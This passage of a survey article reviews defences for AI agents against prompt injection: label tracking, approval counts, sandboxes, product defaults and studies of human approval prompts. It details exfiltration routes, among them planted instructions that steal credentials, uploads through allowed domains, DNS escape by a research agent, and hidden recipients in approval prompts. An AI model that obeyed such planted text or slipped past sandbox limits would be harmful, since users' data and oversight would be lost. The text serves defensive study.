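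Hiding content from an agent can also lead it to guess. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The planner decided that a transaction was suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without inspecting the description. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and the agent broke no policy, but it had acted without the evidence it needed.

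### HITL load and TCR@k

A completion rate counts a blocked call as a failure, even if the user could have quickly approved it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this makes information-flow control look worse than it is. Earlier studies compared secure agents that got no human help with ordinary agents whose actions were all allowed, as if a person had approved each one. The paper's two measures, HITL load and TCR@k, count the approvals instead.

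Suppose an agent attempts n tasks, and let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls it makes on task i. Let v(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that fail the policy check and so need approval, and let C be the set of tasks it completes. Then:

HITL load = Σ v(τᵢ), summed over every i in C

TCR@k = |{i ∈ C : v(τᵢ) ≤ k}| / n

Task completion rate at k (TCR@k) is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. TCR@0 counts only tasks completed with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, with no limit on approvals.

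For example, an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 1 and 10 approvals, and fails the fourth. Its HITL load is 11, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50% and its TCR@10 is 75%. If it had also failed the task with ten approvals, its HITL load would have fallen to 1. A low HITL load is therefore good only if the completion rate doesn't fall.

### Prudentia's results

Prudentia is built on FIDES and enforces the same policies. Its planner can read each tool's policy and the current label on its context, so it can predict which calls will need approval. Before it reveals a hidden variable, it is supposed to call a planning tool, explain why it needs the text and list the actions that will follow. It then chooses between asking for an endorsement and letting the text taint the context. If it chooses the latter, the client reveals all the other variables too, since hiding them would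 no longer avoid any approval prompts.

The researchers built this on FIDES by adding instructions and examples to the planner's prompt, supplying the planning tool and changing the tool that reveals variables. They didn't change the policy enforcement. A planner that doesn't follow its instructions may cause unnecessary approval requests, but it can't skip the policy check because that check runs in ordinary code.

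Kolluri and colleagues compared four agents on AgentDojo. Basic asks before every consequential action. Basic-IFC tracks labels but hides nothing, and asks only about calls that fail the policy check. FIDES and Prudentia also ask about calls that fail the check, but they hide untrusted content. The table gives averages over five runs, and every column except HITL load is a percentage.

| Model | Agent | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 | TCR@2 | TCR@3 | TCR@4 | TCR@∞ |
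|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 59.4 | 28.0 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | Basic-IFC | 39.4 | 38.4 | 66.6 | 70.9 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 7.8 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.3 | 56.3 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 23.8 | 42.5 | 58.4 | 60.4 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 48.2 | 24.3 | 54.4 | 59.6 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | Basic-IFC | 32.4 | 35.5 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
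| o3-mini | FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 16.4 | 59.1 | 66.1 | 67.8 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 48.6 | 32.8 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
| o4-mini | Basic-IFC | 34.6 | 42.5 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 68.9 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 36.8 | 53.2 | 68.5 | 71.3 | 73.6 | 74.8 | 75.7 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 19.2 | 59.4 | 70.3 | 71.8 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
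| GPT-5 | Basic | 52.0 | 35.1 | 63.2 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | Basic-IFC | 40.4 | 43.4 | 66.2 | 69.4 | 70.7 | 70.9 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 57.1 | 72.7 | 73.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 7.3 | 72.7 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Label tracking reduces the number of prompts even without isolation. Basic-IFC completes the same number of tasks as Basic with 22% to 34% fewer approvals. Its only difference from the "ask only in a tainted context" rule is that a message from a tainted context can go out without a prompt if its recipients are allowed to read the data.

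Prudentia's advantage depends on the model. With GPT-5, it needed about a seventh as many approvals as Basic and completed more tasks, nearly all with at most one approval. With GPT-4o, it needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help. FIDES needed very few approvals with GPT-4o partly because of the tasks it failed. Planning around a policy seems to require a capable model, and all four of these models are now old.

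With GPT-4o, Prudentia's extra planning also made tasks cost about four to ten times as much as they did with Basic-IFC, though the average stayed below seven cents per task in every group of tasks.

The second benchmark, WASP, tests agents that use a browser. It has 48 cases on a simulated GitLab site and 36 on a simulated Reddit site, and in each case the user wants to post a comment or upvote a post. Prudentia hid all text written by other users and treated the sites' own buttons and fields as trusted. It completed its tasks without prompting the user, and no attack succeeded.

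| Model | Site | Attack success, Basic | Average prompts, Basic | Tasks completed, Basic | Tasks completed, Prudentia | Turns, Basic | Turns, Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GitLab | 20.8% | 2.87 | 64.6% | 75.0% | 5.45 | 6.14 |
| GPT-4o | Reddit | 47.2% | 1.56 | 36.1% | 55.6% | 8.62 | 8.45 |
| o1 | GitLab | 29.2% | 3.08 | 62.5% | 85.4% | 5.77 | 5.80 |
| o1 | Reddit | 36.1% | 1.67 | 47.2% | 50.0% | 8.47 | 8.39 |
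| o3-mini | GitLab | 14.6% | 3.65 | 72.9% | 72.9% | 6.26 | 5.60 |
| o3-mini | Reddit | 61.1% | 1.08 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 8.44 | 8.52 |
| o4-mini | GitLab | 25.0% | 3.06 | 64.6% | 72.9% | 5.58 | 6.03 |
| o4-mini | Reddit | 52.8% | 1.00 | 36.1% | 63.9% | 8.38 | 8.13 |

The attack figures include every case where planted text diverted the agent, even if the attacker didn't achieve their goal. Prudentia often completed more tasks because planted text never reached its planner.

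WASP suits this design unusually well because all its tasks resemble Task A rather than Task B. For example, an agent can upvote a post without reading it. The results also depend on the sites' own controls being trustworthy. On much of the web they aren't, which is why the branch-steering attack described earlier works with a fake cookie popup inside an advertisement.

### What the prompt count assumes

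These results assume correct labels. In the FIDES experiments, whose policies Kolluri and colleagues adopt, a field counted as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Nobody can label real data this way, because it requires knowing in advance which fields attackers will use. A single field wrongly marked as trusted would let text planted there steer consequential actions without the user being asked.

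HITL load is calculated for runs without attacks, assuming that a person approves every call. But when Kolluri and colleagues say that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo, they assume that a person would review and stop the harmful calls. Together, these assumptions require a user who approves every legitimate call and rejects every malicious one. The HITL load would stay the same even if a real user answered half of the prompts wrongly.

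A task can also expose the user to an attack without triggering any prompts. In one example, the user asks Prudentia for the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The planner predicts no consequential action, so the agent reads the calendar entries and then an email without asking for an endorsement, and it returns the right link. But the agent's reply to the user doesn't count as consequential under these policies, so a hostile calendar entry could have made it show a phishing link with the HITL load still at zero.

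Prompting users less often would also remove a check on ordinary mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues note that label checks can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks. If an agent misunderstands the user and books the wrong room, a label check would not catch the error, because everything in the agent's context is trusted.

### Over-tainting and hidden influence

Labels spread to everything the model writes, even if the untrusted text had no effect on it. If an agent reads a newsletter and the user then asks it to delete an old draft, the client has to treat the deletion as if the newsletter's author might have requested it. Reader sets cause a similar problem. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers. After a planner reads an email that only Ben and a supplier can see, permitted flow therefore stops it from sending Cleo anything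 based on that context.

Costa and colleagues mention, but don't use, a remedy in which the client finds a smaller set of messages that leads the model to nearly the same response. The client then regenerates the response from only those messages and gives it their labels, so the response doesn't carry the newsletter's label if the newsletter made no difference to it.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to measure influence directly. Their system, NeuroTaint, examines the log of an agent's run and looks for three ways in which untrusted data can affect a later action:

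- The content itself reaches the action, perhaps in new words, as when an agent paraphrases a web page in a report.
- The content changes which tool the agent calls but leaves no trace in the arguments.
- The agent stores the content and uses it in another session.

To check whether a source influenced a call, NeuroTaint searches the call's arguments for a marker it had added to the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder in a copy of the history and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. To follow data between sessions, it saves the labels with the stored text and restores them when the agent retrieves that text.

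Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios, half of which contain a real influence. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, and FIDES had 0.522. F1 combines the share of a system's alarms that were right with the share of real influences it found.

The comparison treats FIDES as a detector that raises an alarm when data moves along a known path from one tool to another, so the gap doesn't mean that FIDES would let that many attacks through. Cai and colleagues say FIDES misses cases where a poisoned search result changes the agent's choice of tool. But in the design Costa and colleagues describe, a search result taints the planner's whole context once the planner reads it, so the next consequential call fails the trusted-action policy even if no text was copied. The criticism is more convincing for data that returns in a later session without its label, and for harmless flows that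 a path-based rule flags.

NeuroTaint also works only after the fact, so it can show which source caused a bad action but can't stop the action. Using it to decide when to prompt would be risky because it missed 6.5% of the influences in its own benchmark, and its last test relies on one model's estimate of what another model would have done. An attacker could write text to defeat that test. Over-tainting annoys users, but it doesn't require a correct guess about what influenced the agent.

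### Gateways and permissions for data

A gateway between the client and its servers, like the one Microsoft offers for attaching labels, could enforce the policies instead of the client. A company could then apply one set of rules to agents from several makers. But unless the gateway also controls what enters the context, it can't detect which results the planner has read. It then has to treat every later call as possibly affected by anything it has passed on, which makes over-tainting worse.

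Another approach is to ask about data instead of actions. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system that asks the user whether a specific item, such as a passport number or a file, may go to a specific outside party. It saves the answer and doesn't ask again about that item and party, even in later tasks, unless the user allowed the disclosure only once. Prudentia's approvals, by contrast, don't carry over to later tasks.

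GAAP also keeps a log of what the agent has disclosed. Suppose an agent checks the user in for a flight and later emails the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation might contain the user's passport number. Because the log records that the airline received the number, GAAP treats the confirmation as if it contained the number and checks whether the friend may receive it. By default, GAAP treats a service's output as if it could contain anything the service has received. Annotations on each tool can narrow this down, for instance by recording that an airline never returns a password.

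Task B would probably need about three prompts the first time. GAAP treats the company that runs the model as an outside party, so the user would first have to let the model read the email. One permission to share the email's contents with the booking service would then cover all nine bookings. The third prompt would be for the disclosure that most needs a decision, and it would show the contracts and the outside address. If the user sent a similar email the next week, only a new recipient or a new document would trigger a prompt.

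GAAP's protection doesn't rely on the model, the user's prompt or any trust labels. In tests by Stanley and colleagues, it blocked every attack that tried to disclose private data, including some that succeeded against other advanced systems. It reduced task success by at most 10%.

However, GAAP protects only confidentiality. A planted instruction could make the agent book a hundred rooms or delete files without asking the user, as long as no data went to a new party. GAAP would also allow the false message to Cleo once she had permission to receive the data it was based on. Because GAAP identifies a file by its path, a saved permission would presumably also cover anything the user added to that file later.

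## Removing network access and tools instead of asking

Information-flow rules check each call as it comes up. A client can also take abilities away from the agent before it reads anything, so that fewer calls need a decision. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. To steal data, a hijacked agent has to reach private data and send it somewhere the attacker can see.
2. The client can remove either ability with ordinary software, which planted text can't talk round.
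3. The agent can still do the user's task.

If all three hold, an attacker gains little from an injection, and the client doesn't need to ask the user about possible theft. In *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three capabilities to remove without making an agent much less useful. Removing it prevents only theft, so the client also has to limit what the agent can write.

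The argument applies well to Task A, since the agent only needs to read the email and write one file. Task B needs a live connection to a booking service, which makes the third premise harder to defend.

### What a client can take away

Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands, and a rule that matches the text of a command is easy to evade. Zed points out that a ban on commands beginning with "git" fails as soon as the agent puts the same command in a script. In a sandbox, the operating system limits what a process can open, and every program that process starts inherits the limits. Network traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which forwards requests only to permitted domains.

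Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox has to limit both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Without file limits, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

Network rules can be more specific than a list of domains. The sandboxes in *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents, use a proxy that inspects encrypted connections, so its rules can match the path and request type as well as the host. The policy can also change during a session. Setup runs with broader access, and the proxy closes every connection opened under the setup policy before the agent's first command.

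A read-only mode stops an agent from changing things. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a profile that lets Codex, the company's coding agent, inspect a project without editing it. This prevents damage but may not prevent leaks, because opening a web page also counts as reading.

A client can restrict which addresses a fetch tool may open. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, Claude can't construct addresses and can open only those that have already appeared in the conversation. An instruction to append the user's data to an attacker's address then fails even if the model tries to follow it.

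*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, July 2026) describes a gap in this rule in the Claude app. The tool could also follow links inside pages it had fetched, so an attacker could learn something from which links the agent chose on the attacker's site. Ayush Paul, who reported the gap, used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following such links, which also prevents the agent from following them on honest sites.

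Designers can remove either a browsing agent's access to private data or its means of sending that data out. An agent that browses while signed out of the user's accounts can't open their inbox. One that reads only cached pages sends no request to the site's owner, so it can't leak data to them in the URL. The cached text can still contain a prompt injection.

### Defaults in four products

The table gives the defaults in the products' own documentation. The Codex and Claude Code entries date from June 2026.

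| Product | On by default? | Network | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code, Copilot sandbox | No | Commands can connect out | Workspace, plus some developer-tool folders |
| Codex on the user's machine | Yes | Off for commands; web search uses a cache | Commands can write only in the workspace |
| Claude Code sandbox | No | No domain until the user approves it | Commands can write only in the working folder, but can read most of the computer |
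| ChatGPT Lockdown Mode | No | Web browsing limited to cached pages | No downloads; the user can still upload files |

Visual Studio Code's sandbox leaves the network open unless the user configures limits, so until then it limits damage to files but doesn't prevent stolen data from being sent out. Once the sandbox is on, it restricts commands even at the permission level that skips every prompt.

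According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the cloud version of Codex starts with a setup phase that can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. The software then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled internet access.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes Lockdown Mode as an optional setting for people at higher risk. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the features they lose, including deep research, agent mode and images from the web. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks connected apps from writing to outside services where that conflicts with its protections. In company workspaces, administrators have to choose which apps remain available. The mode does not affect Codex's network access. Personal users can turn it off for a single chat, and an attacker could try to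 persuade them to do so.

### Fewer prompts, and fewer finished tasks

Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Cursor reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents in its code editor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Neither figure measures attacks, and the gap between them means little because the companies had different users and different rules about what needed approval before sandboxing.

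Sandboxing also changes what users are asked to approve. Cursor's sandboxed agents most often request internet access, which an attacker needs to send data out. Users who see fewer requests may read each one more carefully, but they are now deciding whether to restore that access. Zed shows the access an agent requests and the agent's stated reason, which an attacker may have supplied.

In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Model-based checks found nothing unusual because the instruction came from the user. Limits on file and network access would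 have stopped the credentials from being sent, regardless of who appeared to give the instruction.

Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, measured how much such limits interfere with legitimate work. They gave a coding agent jobs such as uploading a status report, in one set of 110 runs and another of 300. Under a restrictive sandbox they observed no harm from any attack, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless cases in one set and 12 of 24 in the other. These numbers are small, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, but the results show the third premise failing on ordinary work.

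Singh and Srinivasa then let a program outside the sandbox send approved requests for the agent. This made the uploads work again, but it also made the theft possible again, because an injected instruction could add a secret to a request addressed to the approved service. A filter that searched requests for complete lines from the secret file kept every harmless task working, but two attacks evaded it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

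### Allowed services as a way out

The same problem has affected released products. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only listed domains. The list included Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to work. Outside researchers planted a file containing instructions and their own API key, and Claude uploaded the user's files to the researchers' account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list.

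Anthropic now describes an entry on such a list as a "capability grant", meaning it permits everything the domain can do. The company fixed this case with a proxy that accepts only the session's own credential. That works for a service Anthropic runs and understands, but a user who allows github.com would need similar rules for every way of publishing there.

Default lists of allowed domains can be long, and someone has to know what each domain accepts. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents in hardened environments using a list of 205 domains adapted from the default for Claude Code on the web. Willison reported in November 2025 that the default list in Google's Antigravity editor included webhook.site. Anyone can use that site to record incoming requests.

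Data can also leave by a route that the filter doesn't check. *Tracekit Box* (2026) cites a report by OpenAI that a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up domain names. No attacker was involved. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes a related weakness in Claude Code's built-in proxy. The proxy relies on the domain name that a program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name a permitted domain and reach another.

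Some actions that look internal can still leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let its agent email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening such a message could leak data by loading images from an outside site.

### Tools and credentials outside the boundary

A command sandbox usually restricts only the commands an agent runs. In Claude Code, the tools that read and edit files, fetch web pages and call MCP servers follow permission rules instead. If a user blocks a domain for commands, a connected MCP server may therefore still be able to send data there. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) lists fifteen ways for a protected file's contents to reach a coding agent, three of which come from the vendor's statements about what its sandbox doesn't cover.

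By default, Zed sandboxes its terminal and fetch tool, but not its edit tool or MCP servers. A hijacked agent could edit a file that runs when the user next builds the project, and the attacker's code would then run outside the sandbox. Programs stored in the project's `.git` folder can also run automatically when the user saves a version of the code, so Zed and Codex partly close this route by making that folder read-only by default. Making the other files that run during a build read-only would leave the agent of little use to a programmer, because those files are part of the project.

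Credentials inside the sandbox weaken it further. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read the files where cloud passwords and SSH keys are usually stored, and they inherit any credentials in the environment variables (settings passed from one program to another). Only the network limit then stops an attacker from getting those secrets. A credential also lets the agent act as the user on any allowed service.

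Claude Code on the web keeps the real GitHub credential outside the agent's environment. The agent's Git program uses a substitute credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch set for the session, and then adds the real credential. Where an agent has to hold a real key, Willison recommends using one for a test account with a strict spending limit, to limit the financial loss if the key is stolen.

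### The work of setting it up

Each exception takes effort and can reopen a gap. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, so a developer who needs it has to run it outside. The sandbox doesn't support native Windows, and on Linux it needs two extra packages. If they are missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, though an organisation can make it refuse to start instead. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, which brings back the approval prompt when the user wants the job finished.

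Anthropic has called sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" for these reasons. Stronger isolation adds other drawbacks. Companies' security teams found that the virtual machine around Claude Cowork also kept out the software they use to monitor employees' computers. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but the logs don't provide live monitoring.

### Restriction or approval

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer, the default for most Claude Code plans. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that this was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But for his own work, he concluded that he should find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

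Willison's example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running the tests. The fetching command runs a second, malicious package that steals data. Because this looks like ordinary setup, Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could catch it. A sandbox can block the theft without recognising the trick. The malicious package could still run, but it couldn't contact its author's server unless that server or a service that accepts uploads was on the list of allowed sites. If the sandbox held no private data, there would be none to steal.

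The main objection to sandboxing is that useful work often needs what the sandbox removes. *Tracekit Box* gives the example of an agent that fixes a test or updates a package. The agent needs the network to install software, credentials to use GitHub and a way to hand back its changes, and an attacker can misuse all three. Anthropic's announcement of the new default (2026) stresses the value of letting agents work for hours without interruption, and reports that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. But people who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and the comparison doesn't isolate a sandbox's effect on productivity.

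The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic advises containing the agent first and steering the model second, and it describes auto mode as a layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. Willison wrote that he was still looking for a productive way to work under tight restrictions.

An agent loses little from having its network access removed if its task can be split into online and offline steps. Codex's cloud version, for example, allows an agent to download its packages first and then read strangers' bug reports offline. Task B can't be split this way because the bookings depend on the email. The client could still allow network access only to the booking service and block access to the contracts folder. The nine bookings would then go through without a prompt, including any that an attacker had altered, and the user would have to send the contracts personally if the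 request for them was genuine.

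## How well people judge approval requests

Isolation and sandboxing reduce the number of decisions that reach the user, but some remain, such as whether to send the folder of contracts in Task B. Kolluri and colleagues' results assume a user who approves every legitimate call and rejects every malicious one. A real user can only do that under four conditions:

- They notice the request and read it.
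- They understand what the action will do.
- They can connect the action with what they asked for and what the agent has done since.
- They can refuse without giving up too much.

### Noticing a dangerous request

Before Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it compared its automated reviewer with people. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

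The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers rejected 6 that the reviewer had allowed, so requiring a tester's approval as well as the reviewer's would have stopped only those 6 more. These figures imply that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the tendency to approve without reading after many similar prompts. The announcement doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was randomized, so the people who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

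Anthropic sells Claude Code and used these results to justify changing it. The setting was also artificial because the testers' own code was never at risk. A developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully, but people who know they are being evaluated also often take more care than usual. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that people miss a rare bad prompt among many harmless ones, but 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how many a developer would catch at work.

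In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would do the same if 97 of every 100 commands were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Anthropic accepts that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they push back on some requests. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is a different judgement from whether a command is dangerous.

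Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Code reviewers also show signs of habituation. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths. The reviewers became less likely to approve human-written code in the same projects, so they hadn't become more lenient in general.

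Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The drop in comments is consistent with both explanations, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to write. Reviewing code also takes longer than answering a permission prompt, so the study gives only indirect support to Anthropic's finding about long sessions.

A more prominent warning helps, but not enough. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 303 people worked with agents that the researchers had compromised. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate from a set of CVs that contained a hidden instruction to the agent. Afterwards, they said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

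| Warning | People who noticed something wrong |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that stopped the work when the agent's output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Three quarters of the people in the last group noticed nothing, even though the alert was designed to appear at the right moment. The differences between the warnings are less certain, because the paper describes three groups of about 100 people in its methods but reports results for groups of 183, 60 and 60.

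The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. In a web search task, 9.8% of people given the notice spotted a problem, compared with 50% of those given the alert. In a travel task, where people had to compare whole itineraries, the figures were 7.9% and 15%. Each alert figure seems to come from only about 20 people.

Warnings can also backfire. Many participants who missed the attack said they trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, because they took them as a sign that the system was protecting them.

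### Understanding what an action will do

Even a careful user can't judge what an approval prompt leaves out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents that had damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so. In 105 of these, the user's review was part of the problem. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sound decision. A few involved both.

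Approval prompts usually show a command but not its effects. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. In another example, an agent builds a project that includes a malicious package. The package reads the user's SSH key and changes their command-line settings, but the prompt shows only an ordinary build command, so even careful reading would not reveal the attack.

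The reports don't show how often this happens. A user who rejects a harmful command has little reason to report it, so the collection contains mostly failures. Most of the reports involve the agent's own mistakes. Zhong and colleagues identified prompt injection as a cause in only 21, but the user faces the same difficulty whether the agent is mistaken or hijacked.

Technical knowledge doesn't seem to make people reliable judges of approval requests. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, 6.8% of people with advanced technical expertise noticed a problem after seeing only the initial notice, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference is small, but it doesn't support the idea that experts can safely rely on prompts. The researchers suggest that experts focus on the quality of the result and take the process behind it for granted.

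A prompt can also leave out part of the action if a hijacked agent writes the description. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The hijacked agent adds a blind copy to the attacker's address but doesn't mention it in the description, so everything the user sees in the prompt matches the request.

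The remedy is for trusted software to write the prompt from the actual tool call. The prompt would then list both recipients and show the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. The software also has to ensure that the call the user approved is the one that runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could test this property in eight. In four of those eight, the call could change after approval.

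European payment rules deal with a similar risk by making the confirmation code for an online payment valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

In tests with 15 language models as approvers, showing the actual call raised the share of attacks they caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. No people took part, so these figures don't show how many users would notice the second recipient, but they do show that the call contained the necessary information that the agent's description left out.

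### Connecting an action with earlier steps

A harmful action can look harmless even when the approval request describes it accurately. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

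The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of how the agent made the file, so a user who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

Their Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen that makes this connection for the user. Software outside the agent records every tool call and tracks which files came from which sources, as information-flow control does. The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the exact transfer. A sentence above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The screen doesn't label the transfer a violation, so the user still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

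Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. Twenty people used each screen, and each person judged 12 requests, half of them malicious.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Description plus the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
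| Exact arguments, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the same facts as the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last screen, the ledger, gives the same facts as the log but arranges them around the consequence. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with each screen.

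With the extra information in the ledger, people took about twice as long as with the short description, and they refused more legitimate requests. These drawbacks would matter more in ordinary use, where attacks are rare.

Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests were malicious and people behaved as they did in the study. The ledger would stop about three more attacks than the short description, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and spend almost five more hours answering prompts. Real users would probably not stay that careful, and would start to approve more requests, including malicious ones.

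The ledger also depends on accurate records. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations. When it misses one, the screen can make the action look more harmless than it is. The researchers recommend testing whether people notice when the summary is wrong, because a clear but incorrect explanation could be more persuasive than a confusing log.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of this risk. It describes three small studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. In the last study, 12 people judged whether the agent's answers were correct, using either the normal record of its steps or a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

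| Measure | Normal record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With so few people, the differences in accuracy and speed could be due to chance. The rise in misplaced confidence is somewhat better supported, although its interval only just excludes zero. Misplaced confidence is a problem for approval prompts because a user who is wrongly confident has less reason to investigate further.

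People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. In the second study, participants identified only 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements. The tasks weren't evenly balanced between the displays, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. The result still suggests that an orderly account of the agent's work can distract people from a mistake in its answer. These studies tested ordinary errors, whereas an attacker could deliberately choose steps that look reasonable.

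### Refusing at a bearable cost

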